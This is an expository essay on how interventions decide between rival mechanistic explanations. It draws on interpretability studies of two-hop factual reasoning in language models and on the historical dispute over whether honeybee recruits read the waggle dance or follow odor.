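# Deciding between rival mechanistic explanations of a model's behavior: interventions and the lessons of the honeybee dance dispute

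## When two explanations of the same behavior compete

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behavior by identifying the parts inside a system, what each does, and how they affect one another. Biologists look for such explanations of animal behavior, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of computer science, look for them in artificial neural networks. In both fields, very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a correct description of what an animal or a network does does not show how it does it.

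Honeybees are a famous example. A forager that has found food flies home and dances, and soon other bees that have never been to the food, called recruits, arrive there. The recruits may have learned the food's direction and distance from the dance, or they may have picked up the food's smell from the dancer and searched for it.

The same problem arises with language models. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how the model gets this answer. It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. The answer "Austin" fits both explanations. Researchers call this kind of prompt a two-hop question and the intermediate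 item, here Texas, the bridge entity.

### The parts of a language model

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The model has dozens of layers, or rounds of computation, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory for all the layers.

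Two kinds of part do the work inside a layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons, simple units that each produce one number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer, apart from a rescaling step, as a sum:

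vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus all the contributions from heads and MLPs so far. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one contribution without changing the other terms in the sum, although later layers will then compute from the changed total.

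A part's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behavior.

### Disagreements about parts, information and algorithm

Two people who disagree about how Claude arrives at the answer "Austin" may disagree about which parts of the model matter, what information those parts carry, or what algorithm they implement. It helps to separate these questions, because evidence about one often doesn't settle the others.

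Two explanations may disagree about which parts of the model produce the behavior. One researcher may credit a few attention heads in the middle layers and another an MLP in a later layer. They may even disagree about what counts as a part. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers instead use directions in the activation vector, which are patterns spread over many neurons, as their units.

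Now suppose a certain activation at the word "Dallas" matters in both explanations. It could represent "Texas", something vaguer such as "a place in the southern United States", or already some of "Austin". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle, which is the internal item itself, and the content, which is what it stands for. They complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both.

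Two explanations can agree on vehicle and content and still disagree about the algorithm. For example, a model might recall Austin directly from Dallas while also representing Texas as a by-product that nothing downstream uses. *Verbalizable Representations* gives evidence that a model can represent information without using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in its activations whatever the task. After they overwrote it with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Because the information was present in both cases, the researchers had to change it to find out that only the first task depended on it.

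### Rival, compatible and equivalent explanations

Two explanations are rivals if they predict different results for at least one possible intervention, where an intervention sets some internal part of the model to a chosen value. "Claude reaches Austin only through Texas" and "Claude recalls Austin only from Dallas" are rivals, but without the word "only" both could be true.

In this case, both explanations are true. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku does real two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had expected, on general grounds, that a large model probably adds up the contributions of several pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to reasoning in steps.

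*CaKE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, tests for such mixtures. The researchers picked two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even when they left out the middle relation. For example, the model could name the right capital for the Eiffel Tower without any mention of the country where the tower stands, which looks like direct association. The researchers then edited the underlying fact, so that the tower stood in a different country, and asked the full question. In about 65% of cases, the model gave the new capital. A direct link from tower to capital would have kept producing the old one, so in those cases the bridge entity (here, the country) must have had some influence, even though a shortcut was available. The remaining 35% are ambiguous, since either a dominant shortcut or a failed edit would produce them.

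Mechanisms can also coexist by handling different questions. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 kinds, such as "mother of song's singer". On average, signs of both steps appeared together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance, which is a weak result. But for up to 23% of the kinds, the figure was above 80%. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes studies in which changing the bridge entity changes the answer and others in which models skip it. In one of the latter, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once shortcuts were no longer available. A claim like "language models find the intermediate fact" can therefore be tested only if it specifies the model, the kind of question, and how much of the answer comes by that route.

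The claim that both explanations are right is also a hypothesis with rivals. If two routes run in parallel and each is enough to produce "Austin", the model should still give that answer when either one is disabled, but if there is only one route, disabling it should remove the answer.

In a third situation, two explanations only appear to compete. One researcher describes Claude as looking up the state and then its capital. Another describes attention heads that copy a vector from "Dallas" to the last position, and an MLP that transforms it. These may be two descriptions of one mechanism, much as "the neuron fires" and "ion channels open and close" are. Williams and colleagues argue that complex systems have no single correct decomposition, and that the choice of level depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or understanding generalization. That seems right, but it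 should not be used to dismiss real disagreements. The explanations are equivalent if every intervention that one researcher describes can be translated into the other's terms and both researchers expect the same result each time. Choosing between them is then a matter of convenience. If the researchers expect different results for even one intervention, the explanations are rivals, whatever their level.

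### Why an intervention can decide where observation cannot

The two accounts of the Dallas question can be written as functions:

- two steps: answer = capital(state(city))
- direct recall: answer = recall(city)

Both explanations predict the same output for every city the model gets right, so testing more cities or recording the answers more accurately will not distinguish them. Looking inside the model is of limited help, because Dallas, Texas and Austin always occur together in ordinary use, and a model that recalls Austin directly may represent Texas anyway.

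An intervention can make the two explanations predict different answers. Researchers can leave "Dallas" in the prompt but overwrite the model's internal state for Texas with the one for California. If the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital, it should now say "Sacramento". If it goes directly from Dallas to Austin, it should still say "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues made this swap, Claude said "Sacramento". Bee researchers also had to separate two explanations, because a dance and a food odor ordinarily lead bees to the same place. Interventions can test cases that never arise naturally, though there are theoretical limits to how far they can narrow down the possible explanations. Neural networks are unusually well suited to interventions because anyone with access to a model's internals can read and overwrite any activation.

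Behavior can help decide between hypotheses when they predict different results in the case at hand, and a well-chosen question can sometimes make their predictions differ without anyone examining the model's internals. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that hardly anyone would have written down before, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer at once, without writing out steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31%, and the older GPT-4 got 9.7%. Memorized answers are a poor explanation of 60% on questions like these. But a model's performance when recall is unavailable doesn't tell us what the same model does with Dallas, where recall is available.

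*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts, which no training text can have combined. After training on them, models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. A success is strong evidence of reasoning in steps, but a failure is ambiguous because a model may store facts learned in a short burst of extra training differently from those it met throughout its original training.

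### How much an outcome counts

One can put a number on all this. Call the two-step account H1 and direct recall H2. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is

P(outcome given H1) / P(outcome given H2)

and it gives the factor by which the outcome should shift the odds between them. Here are some invented but reasonable figures:

| Outcome | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
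| Correct answer to an ordinary question | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Answer changes after an intervention | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Answer stays the same after it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/9 |
| Answer changes in two independent trials | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |

A skeptic who starts at 10 to 1 against H1 stays there after a thousand correct answers, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. Two independent changes multiply the odds by 81, to about 8 to 1 in favor. A change in one trial and no change in another cancel out.

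The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are easy to get wrong. Ten rewordings of the Dallas question are not ten independent trials, because if a quirk of the Texas activation produced the first change, it probably produced the other nine as well. The denominator is also easy to underestimate, because overwriting part of a network can damage it, and a damaged network may stop saying "Austin" whichever hypothesis is true. If damage alone would dislodge the answer half the time, the likelihood ratio for a change is 0.9 to 0.5, less than 2 to 1. A switch to "Sacramento" is therefore much stronger evidence than the loss of "Austin" alone, since damage would rarely produce that particular answer.

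The ratio compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. The pattern for California might itself partly encode "Sacramento", in which case the swap would work even if the model never looked up a capital. The ratio between H1 and that hypothesis is near 1, even if the experiment strongly favors H1 over H2.

### What depends on the answer

It matters which of two mechanisms produces a behavior partly because mechanisms that have given the same answers so far may give different ones on new inputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model does well on anglers' photographs but may be unreliable on underwater photographs, where no fingers are visible.

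Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, watched one mechanism take over from another during training. They trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up facts and two-hop combinations of some of them. It soon answered nearly all the training combinations correctly, and continued to do so. Early on, it failed on combinations it had not seen, which suggests that it had memorized the others. Much later it solved new combinations too, as it came to represent a bridge entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. Accuracy on the training combinations alone would not have revealed this change. Even after the change, the model failed whenever the second step used a fact that it had met only by itself and never as the second step of a combination.

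The right repair also depends on the mechanism. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls complex facts whole, correcting the simple facts beneath them will never be enough. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a repair that only appeared to work. After fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a new fact, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship, three models stated the fact 97 to 100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time.

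A common diagnosis is that such models have not learned to reason with the new fact, which suggests giving them practice questions. Shi argues instead that the reasoning is intact, but that the internal state for the person's country still resembles the old country in the middle layers, where the reasoning takes place. The two diagnoses predict different results from correcting that state. Shi replaced it with the state produced by the word "Japan" and changed nothing else. Accuracy on Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%, with smaller gains on the other two models. On Qwen2.5, practice questions of the kind used in *CaKE* gave 27–34%, hardly better than plain fine-tuning, while a training method that directly targets the faulty state reached 62–71%.

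## Observations of bees that fit both dance and odor

Both sides of the honeybee dispute accepted that a returning forager's dance matches the position of the food. They disagreed about whether recruits use the match at all.

### The code in the dance

A forager that returns from good food close to the hive performs a round dance, running in small circles on the comb, alternately to the right and to the left. After a longer flight, it performs a waggle dance instead. It runs straight ahead briefly while shaking its abdomen and buzzing, circles back to its starting point, repeats the run, and circles back on the other side, tracing a squat figure eight.

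The straight part, or waggle run, varies with both the distance and the direction of the food. The zoologist Karl von Frisch (1973), in *Decoding the Language of the Bee*, gives its duration as about half a second for food 200 m away and about 4 seconds for food at 4,500 m. Direction is more complicated, because bees normally dance in the dark on a vertical comb, where they cannot see the sun. The upward direction takes the sun's place. A run straight up corresponds to food in the direction of the sun, and a run 40° to the left of vertical corresponds to food 40° to the left of the sun. As a formula:

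compass direction of the food = compass direction of the sun + angle of the run from vertical

Angles to the right of vertical count as positive and angles to the left as negative. Suppose the sun is at 120°, roughly east-southeast, and a forager's runs point 40° to the left of vertical. The food lies at 120° − 40° = 80°, just north of east. If each run lasts a little over a second, and duration rises about evenly with distance, the food is roughly a kilometer away. When the sun has moved to 150° later in the morning, the food is still at 80°, so the same forager runs 70° to the left of vertical.

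### How von Frisch changed his mind

Von Frisch at first explained recruitment by smell. He fed foragers peppermint-scented syrup next to the hive and set out more bowls of syrup in the surrounding meadow, each on a card scented with peppermint, lavender, fennel or thyme. Within minutes recruits arrived at the peppermint bowls and ignored the rest. When he changed the scent at the feeder, recruits went to the new scent. They had evidently picked it up from the dancer's body, and scent alone was enough to explain these results.

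Von Frisch had already seen waggle dances, but he misunderstood them. Visscher (2003), in the encyclopedia entry *Dance Language*, traces the mistake to the small walled garden in Munich where von Frisch worked. The bees he fed syrup came from very close by and did round dances, while the bees doing waggle dances often carried pollen. He concluded that round dances stood for nectar and waggle dances for pollen. Food type and distance had varied together, and for about 25 years he attributed the difference in dances to food type instead of distance. In 1944 and 1945, after the war had driven him to the Austrian countryside, he put syrup feeders far from the hive and saw waggle dances for syrup too. He also found that the waggle runs varied with the food's distance and direction.

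Smell could still have guided recruits to these distant feeders. A forager at a rich feeder opens a scent gland on its abdomen, and the scent attracts other bees. Von Frisch sealed his foragers' glands with shellac, and recruits still found the feeder. His critics later objected that shellac itself has a strong smell, and that newly arriving recruits also open their glands.

### The fan and step experiments

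To measure how closely recruits follow a dance, von Frisch set out plates that carried scent but no food. In the fan experiment, which tested direction, he first trained numbered foragers to a feeder, for example 600 m from the hive. The syrup was strong enough to keep them coming but too weak to make them dance. He then placed seven plates 15° apart in an arc 550 m from the hive. Once the plates were out, he switched to strong syrup with a little of the same scent. The foragers began to dance, and observers counted the recruits arriving at each plate during the next 50 minutes. Most came to plates in the direction of the feeder.

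The step experiment tested distance in the same way, with the plates in a single line from near the hive to well beyond the feeder. In one case the feeder was 2,000 m away and the count lasted three hours. Recruits again concentrated around the distance that the dances indicated.

Von Frisch did not count recruits that landed at the feeder, because the food and the visiting foragers made it more attractive than the plates. The plates all had the same scent and no food. If recruits had only been looking for that scent, they seemed to have no reason to prefer the plates near the feeder, and with the feeder 2 km away, they could hardly have smelled it from the hive.

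Von Frisch had put the same things on each plate, but the plates' surroundings differed. In the fan experiment, the plate in the right direction stood 50 m from a dish where foragers were feeding, releasing scent and flying home, and the other plates stood farther from this activity. In a review of *Anatomy of a Controversy* (1990), a book by two of von Frisch's critics, the psychologist Dominic Massaro adds that the feeder tended to be near the middle of the array. A bee wandering among several sources of the same scent might well end up near the middle without guidance from a dance.

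Von Frisch answered the point about the middle of the array with experiments in which the feeder was at the edge of the fan or even outside it, and recruits still came in its direction. When he moved a feeder 15° to one side, the stream of recruits turned with it. These results rule out the middle of the array as a full explanation, but they don't rule out the foragers' odor, because the foragers had moved too.

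### The challenge from Wenner, Johnson and Wells

In 1967 the American biologists Adrian Wenner and Dennis Johnson proposed that recruits find food by smell alone, without using the angle or duration of the waggle run. On their account, following a dancer excites a bee and teaches it the mixture of odors from the food, the surrounding plants and other bees. The recruit then leaves the hive, drops downwind, often by 200 m or more, and searches until it detects a trace of that mixture, which it follows upwind to the source.

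Wenner tested whether recruits use distance information by setting up four sites in a line, all offering the same scented food. He used a second colony of lighter-colored bees to supply forager odor at sites the first colony's dancers had never visited. The table gives the percentage of the first colony's recruits that arrived at each site.

| Where foragers were feeding | 200 m | 300 m | 400 m | 500 m |
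| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First colony at 400 m, none elsewhere | 10 | 14 | 74 | 2 |
| First colony at 400 m, second colony at 200, 300 and 400 m | 18 | 48 | 33 | about 1 |
| First colony at 500 m, second colony at all four sites | 6 | 43 | 42 | 9 |

When only the site that the dances indicated had foragers, three quarters of the recruits went there, as von Frisch would have expected. Only 9% did so when every site had foragers. Recruits from the second colony, whose dancers had visited all four sites, spread out in the same way. The spread was also close to the 12, 38, 38 and 12% that Wenner and Johnson calculated for bees scattered at random around the middle of the line. Johnson reported a similar result for direction, with most recruits still coming to the central sites after he had moved the dancers' feeder.

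Von Frisch objected that a recruit bound for 400 m had to fly over the nearer sites, where the sight and smell of feeding bees might stop it, especially as a strong wind was keeping the bees close to the ground. He also blamed the wind for Johnson's result. The objection to the line of sites is fair, since that layout cannot distinguish a recruit that ignored the dance from one that followed it and landed early. But if forager odor can override the dance when the two conflict, it could also have drawn recruits to the right plates in von Frisch's own experiments, where foragers were feeding only at the place the dance indicated.

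*Do Honey Bees Have a Language?* (Wells and Wenner, 1973) describes an experiment with scent at a site that no forager had visited. Three sites lay 200 m from the hive and about 150 m apart, with a breeze blowing from site 1 across site 2 to site 3. On one day, ten foragers collected scented syrup at each of sites 1 and 3. On a later day, the researchers gave these foragers unscented syrup and put scented syrup at site 2. Over four repetitions, they caught 25 recruits at site 1, 224 at site 2 and 8 at site 3, although the dances could have indicated only sites 1 and 3.

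The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the scent had distracted recruits on their way to the sites indicated by the dance. Wells and Wenner replied that site 2 was downwind of site 1, so a bee bound for site 1 could hardly have smelled site 2. But Friesen, who also favored smell, reported in *The Search Dynamics of Recruited Honey Bees, Apis mellifera ligustica Spinola* (1973) that recruits that had lost a scent flew rapidly downwind and then approached again from there. A bee that had followed a dance to site 1 and found no scent could still have reached site 2 the same way.

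### Slow searches and unscented food

Von Frisch had written that the dance lets recruits "fly rapidly and with certainty to the indicated flowers". Measurements from the early 1970s did not support this, even those by researchers who believed in the dance. Friesen compares three such studies, with feeders 120 or 200 m from the hive. The direct flight should have taken about 30 seconds, but successful recruits took an average of 3.2, 8.5 and about 13 minutes in the three studies. Most bees that followed a dance never arrived. In the study with the slowest recruits, by James Gould and colleagues, 37 of 277 dance followers reached a feeder, and Wells and Wenner note that 12 of those 37 went to the wrong one, on the opposite side of the hive.

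These figures are strong evidence against "rapidly and with certainty", but they do not show where the bees spent the time. A recruit that takes ten minutes may have wandered over the whole neighborhood, or it may have flown straight to the right area and searched there for nine and a half minutes. The other 25 of Gould's 37 recruits went to the correct side. If each side had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in twenty. Wells and Wenner answered that the two sites may have smelled different to bees.

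Friesen tried to map where recruits searched. While foragers collected food 360 m from the hive, a single scented dish stood at one of eleven positions around the hive, 150 m out, and later moved to another. Friesen caught the most recruits when the dish was on the foragers' flight path. When the wind blew across that path, many recruits also arrived at positions to either side of it. Friesen concluded that recruits track odor along the foragers' route. But the dance indicates the same direction, so von Frisch would also have predicted a concentration of bees there.

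In the critics' most striking result, unscented feeders attracted almost no recruits. On 25 July 1968, Wenner, Wells and Johnson let ten foragers feed at each of four such sites for three hours. The foragers made 1,374 round trips, and the hive held about 60,000 bees, yet only five recruits arrived. Friesen, who quotes this result from the original 1969 report, saw a similar drop during a single morning, when recruits almost stopped arriving once the syrup no longer contained cinnamon oil, although the foragers kept coming. In an earlier trial, some recruits had found unscented dishes, but they took little interest in the food and investigated the paper towelling underneath, which apparently had a smell that no human observer had noticed.

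Smell therefore seems nearly necessary for finding a dish, but that does not make it sufficient. If a dance brought recruits to the right area and smell guided them over the last stretch, removing the scent would also cut arrivals to almost nothing, because a dish of syrup is a tiny target in a field. Von Frisch had always given smell a part in recruitment, so the results from unscented feeders do not refute his account, only one in which recruits need nothing but the dance.

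### The tilted hive and the detour

Von Frisch's best reply was an experiment in which he changed the dances without changing anything outdoors. Foragers were collecting food 230 m from the hive, and plates with the same scent stood in four directions. He laid the hive on its side and screened off the sky, so the dancers couldn't use gravity or the sun to orient themselves. Their waggle runs pointed in all directions, and recruits came to the plates in all four directions. When he set the hive upright again, the runs indicated the direction of the feeder, and within ten minutes recruits were arriving only at plates in that direction.

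Wells and Wenner responded by putting feeders 150 m east and west of a hive, with stronger syrup at one, and arranging the hive so that foragers danced on a horizontal surface. Of nearly 1,800 dances by marked foragers, only 50 seemed to indicate any direction. Recruits nevertheless preferred the site that most of the dancers had visited. So smell, or something else at the sites, can produce a preference when the dances contain no direction.

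That still does not explain von Frisch's result, in which recruits narrowed their search once the dances indicated direction again. The order of the two conditions might have mattered, because the upright hive came second and Wenner and Johnson had warned that recruits in a long experiment may learn where there is no food. But the search narrowed within ten minutes, which makes this explanation hard to believe. Visscher also lists the tilted hive among the results that smell alone does not readily explain.

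The detour experiment is weaker. Von Frisch trained foragers to fly around a rocky ridge to a feeder on the other side. Their dances indicated the straight line over the ridge, which they had never flown. He put scent plates on top of the ridge and others 50 m to the side of the straight line. In 90 minutes, eight recruits came to the top, three to the side plates and 23 to the feeder. He argued that recruits must have learned the direction in the hive, since the foragers could not have left a scent trail over the ridge. Wells and Wenner replied that nobody knew what path the 23 had taken or how long they had searched, and that their own account did not require recruits to follow the foragers' route. If so, the only remaining evidence for the dance is the difference between the eight recruits at the top and the three at the side plates.

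By this stage each side could explain almost any result. Wells and Wenner correctly pointed out that no experiment can prove that two places smell the same to a bee, which also let them attribute any preference for the dancers' site to an unmeasured odor. Martin Lindauer, a former student of von Frisch, trained foragers to the outer two of three sites and found about a quarter of the recruits at the middle one. He suggested that these bees had followed dances for both outer sites and combined the directions.

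### Information in the dance and information that bees use

Massaro frames the central question with two terms from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A signal has ecological validity to the extent that it reflects some fact about the world, and functional validity to the extent that a receiver uses it. For example, an object's height in a person's field of view indicates its distance, but only an experiment can show whether people use height to judge distance. The dance clearly has ecological validity, since von Frisch could watch a forager through the glass wall of a hive and work out where it had been, but this doesn't show that bees can read the dance. The word "Spanish" in Claude's activations raised the same problem, because it was present even during a task that did not depend on it.

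Lindauer argued from evolution that every structure and behavior in nature has a function, so the information in the dance probably reaches other bees. A chapter in *How Animals Communicate* includes a related objection, that the critics had no explanation for the "remarkable coincidence" between the dance and the location of the food.

Wells and Wenner answered with the example of the male oriental fruit fly. Methyl eugenol, a chemical found in neither the female flies nor their natural food, once drew 1,300 males half a mile upwind to a treated screen. Males with free access to it feed until they die. The example shows that animals do useless and even fatal things, but a response to an unusual chemical is a poor parallel for something bees do every day.

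Massaro's review describes closer parallels in other insects. Some moths tremble after landing, and the longer they have flown, the longer they tremble. A ladybird beetle walks at a fixed angle to the sun, and if someone turns the surface vertical, it walks at the same angle to the vertical. Together these behaviors match both parts of the bees' code, distance and direction, yet nobody has proposed that the moths or beetles are communicating. The code could therefore be a by-product of how insect nervous systems handle angles and recover from flight.

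Unlike moths and beetles, bees have an audience that follows the dancer closely. Foragers also dance less as the food gets poorer, which suggests that the dance does something for the colony. The critics could accept that too. On their account, the dance sends bees out to search and passes on the smell of the food, and it could do both even if no bee ever read the angle. The evolutionary argument justifies a higher prior probability that bees read the dance, but it cannot replace an experiment.

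In nearly all the experiments so far, the dances indicated the place where the foragers were feeding, and the foragers' odor was also strongest there. Gould, who later got dancers to indicate places they had not visited, judged that the predictions of the two theories had been "virtually identical".

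## Experiments that made dance and odor predict different places

To separate the two explanations, an experiment had to make foragers feed in one place while their dances indicated another. Recruits that read the dance should then go to the place it indicated, while recruits that rely only on smell should go to where the foragers were feeding or spread out over every place with the right scent. The American biologist James Gould arranged this and published the results in *Science* in 1975.

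### Gould's lamp

Bees dancing in a dark hive use the upward direction in place of the sun. If a bright enough light shines on the comb, they treat it as the sun and orient to it. How bright it has to be depends on the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of the head that sense light intensity. *The Honeybee Dance-Language Controversy* (Gadagkar, 1996) describes how Gould painted over the foragers' ocelli and put a strong lamp near the comb. The painted foragers ignored the lamp and danced relative to gravity, as they would in the dark. The recruits had unpainted ocelli, so they took the lamp for the sun and read the same dance relative to it.

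The size of the recruits' error follows from the geometry:

direction recruits should fly = compass direction of the sun + angle of the run from vertical − angle of the lamp from vertical

In the earlier example, the sun was at 120° and the forager's runs pointed 40° to the left of vertical, so the food was at 80°. If a lamp is placed 60° to the left of vertical, the same runs point 20° to the right of the lamp. A recruit that reads the runs relative to the lamp should fly 20° to the right of the sun, at 140°, which is 60° away from the food. Moving the lamp changes the place the dance indicates to recruits without moving the foragers, the food or any of the odors outdoors. The swap of California for Texas inside Claude worked on the same principle.

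In one set of trials, recruits could arrive at any of six stations. Gould ran the trials with foragers trained either with dilute syrup or by Wenner's procedure.

| Training | Recruits caught | At the station the dance indicated | Share | Expected if all six were equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilute syrup | 167 | 98 | 59% | 28 |
| Wenner's method | 322 | 60 | 19% | 54 |

The first result is about 15 standard deviations above chance. The second is less than one, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in five. These calculations treat each recruit as independent, which is generous, since bees tested on the same day share the same wind and dancers. But no reasonable correction for this would account for the difference between 98 and 28.

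As a rough model, suppose some recruits follow the dance to the correct station and the rest spread evenly over all six. A result of 59% then implies that about half the recruits followed the dance, while 19% implies that only about 2% did, and possibly none.

Gould concluded that bees use the dance together with odor, or odor alone, depending on conditions. This also explained why two groups of competent researchers had been getting opposite results. Von Frisch had kept his foragers on weak syrup until the test began. When the food is richer during training, foragers dance and recruits start searching before the count begins, and the colony has time to learn the food's smell. This plausibly explains the difference, but the counts show only that the training mattered, not which feature of it did.

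Von Frisch's own experiments had never ruled out the explanation that foragers' odor draws recruits to the place where the foragers are feeding. The experiment with dilute syrup does rule it out, because no foragers were feeding at the station the dances indicated. It also rules out a scent trail along the foragers' route. It does not show that smell was unimportant, because 69 of the 167 recruits went to other stations. Gould, like everyone before him, counted only bees that arrived at a station. Most bees that follow a dance never reach one, and the count cannot show where those bees went or how the successful ones got there.

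Gadagkar writes that even this experiment did not end the controversy. The lamp changed how recruits read the dance, but one remaining difficulty was that the dancers were live bees, which also carry odors, make sounds, give out samples of food and perhaps do other things that nobody has noticed. An experimenter who wanted to know which of these mattered would have to build an artificial dancer.

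### A mechanical dancer

Several people had tried to imitate the dance with wooden or plastic models, or by moving paralyzed bees about on the comb. The bees in the hive took a great interest in these objects but did not fly out to look for food. *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model* (Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues, 1992) reports the first success, with a brass model the length of a worker bee. Its wings were a piece of razor blade that vibrated at about 280 Hz, producing air currents like those around a live dancer. A plotter moved the model in a figure eight, a motor made it waggle, and a computer corrected the angle every three minutes as the sun moved. After every tenth circuit, the model stopped and released a drop of scented sugar water. The researchers coated it in beeswax and left it in the hive for 12 hours before use, because bees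 were liable to attack a model that did not smell of the colony.

To test direction, the researchers placed eight baits around the hive, 370 m out and 45° apart. Each bait had the same floral scent as the sugar water but contained no food. On two consecutive days with the same wind direction, they programmed the model bee to indicate directions 90° apart. Observers counted 55 bees at the baits, and about 80% of them came to the one in the indicated direction, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

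Odor can explain very little of this result. The model bee had never left the hive, so it could not have marked a feeder, laid a trail or brought back the smell of a particular place. The baits smelled the same, and when the direction indicated by the dance changed, the bees' destination changed with it, while the wind did not. But Gadagkar goes too far in taking the result to show that bees can find food "in the absence of smell". Both the model and the baits were scented, and observers counted bees that circled or landed on a scented jar. The dance determined which jar the bees came to, but they may well have needed the scent to find it.

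The model was less effective at conveying distance. The researchers put seven baits in a line, between 100 and 1,500 m from the hive. In two experiments in which the model indicated 1,500 m, 20% and 36% of the bees appeared at the three farthest baits, compared with 4% and 7% in two experiments in which it indicated 250 m. The indicated distance did affect where bees searched, but most stayed near the hive in both cases, whereas most recruits of live dancers fly to about the right distance. Michelsen and colleagues suggest that the model's signals may have conflicted. Live dancers vibrate their wings at about 315 Hz for food 50 m away and 207 Hz for food 1,600 m away, so the model's constant 280 Hz may have indicated a short flight even when its waggle run indicated a long one.

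The team also made parts of the dance contradict each other to find out which part bees read. Both the waggle run and the run back to the start take longer when food is farther away, so observation cannot show which one matters. When the researchers gave one of them the duration for 250 m and the other the duration for 1,500 m, the bees' search distance matched the waggle run. They then moved the waggle run onto one of the return paths, so that it pointed the opposite way from the figure eight as a whole. About half the bees went in the direction of the waggle run and fewer than a tenth in the direction of the figure eight.

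The next experiments show how easily a single conflict experiment can mislead. During a normal waggle run the dancer both waggles and makes a sound. The researchers left the waggling in the middle of the figure and moved the sound to the return runs. In the trials that recruited bees, the bees went where the sound indicated. That result alone would have been good evidence that sound carries the direction. But when the researchers left the sound in the middle and moved the waggling, the bees went where the waggling indicated. The researchers concluded that waggling and sound are largely redundant. The results do not explain why bees preferred whichever one was on the return runs.

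There are also practical reasons for caution. Live dancers recruited five to ten times as many bees as the model did, and the published results took 14 weeks of work over three years. Observers did not catch the unmarked bees at the baits, so they may have counted some twice. Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, add that the 1992 team did not film the bees around the model and could not track their flights, so it is unclear how the recruits picked up the information or what part odor played in the field. These are fair objections to any detailed account of how recruitment works, but they only weakly challenge the claim that bees got the direction from the model, because they don't explain why bees preferred one of eight identical baits and then, the next day, a different one. Wenner was nevertheless still arguing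 against the dance hypothesis in 2002.

### Recruits on radar

Harmonic radar lets experimenters follow recruits for several hundred meters to find out how they get to their destination. The experimenter glues a tiny transponder to a bee's back. The transponder returns the radar signal at a different frequency, so the bee stands out from trees and ground.

In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tracked bees that had just followed a dance for an unscented feeder. The 19 bees released at the hive flew in roughly the direction and for roughly the distance that the dance had indicated. Another 17 were carried to release points 200 to 250 m away. If these bees had been following a smell or a route marked by foragers, they should have turned toward the feeder or the route. Instead they flew the course they would have flown from the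 hive, which took them to a place where there had never been a feeder.

The slow searches observed in the early 1970s did not show whether recruits wander all over the neighborhood or fly straight to the right area and search there. The radar tracks support the second explanation. They also avoid the problem with counting arrivals, because the radar recorded bees whether or not they found anything.

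Only two of the recruits reached the feeder. Those who think smell is necessary can cite this result, which agrees with Wenner's finding that unscented feeders attract almost no bees. But it doesn't support the claim that recruits ignore the dance, because the 17 displaced bees flew accurately to the wrong place, and nothing about the smell of the area would have sent them there.

Later work suggests that recruits do more than fly out a memorized course. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, also caught recruits as they left the hive, released them at distant sites and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew straight in roughly the direction the dance indicated. Menzel (2023) covers this work in a review, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, and reports that many bees then set off on searches toward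 the true location of the food. Some started these searches along the first flight, and others on the way back to the release site.

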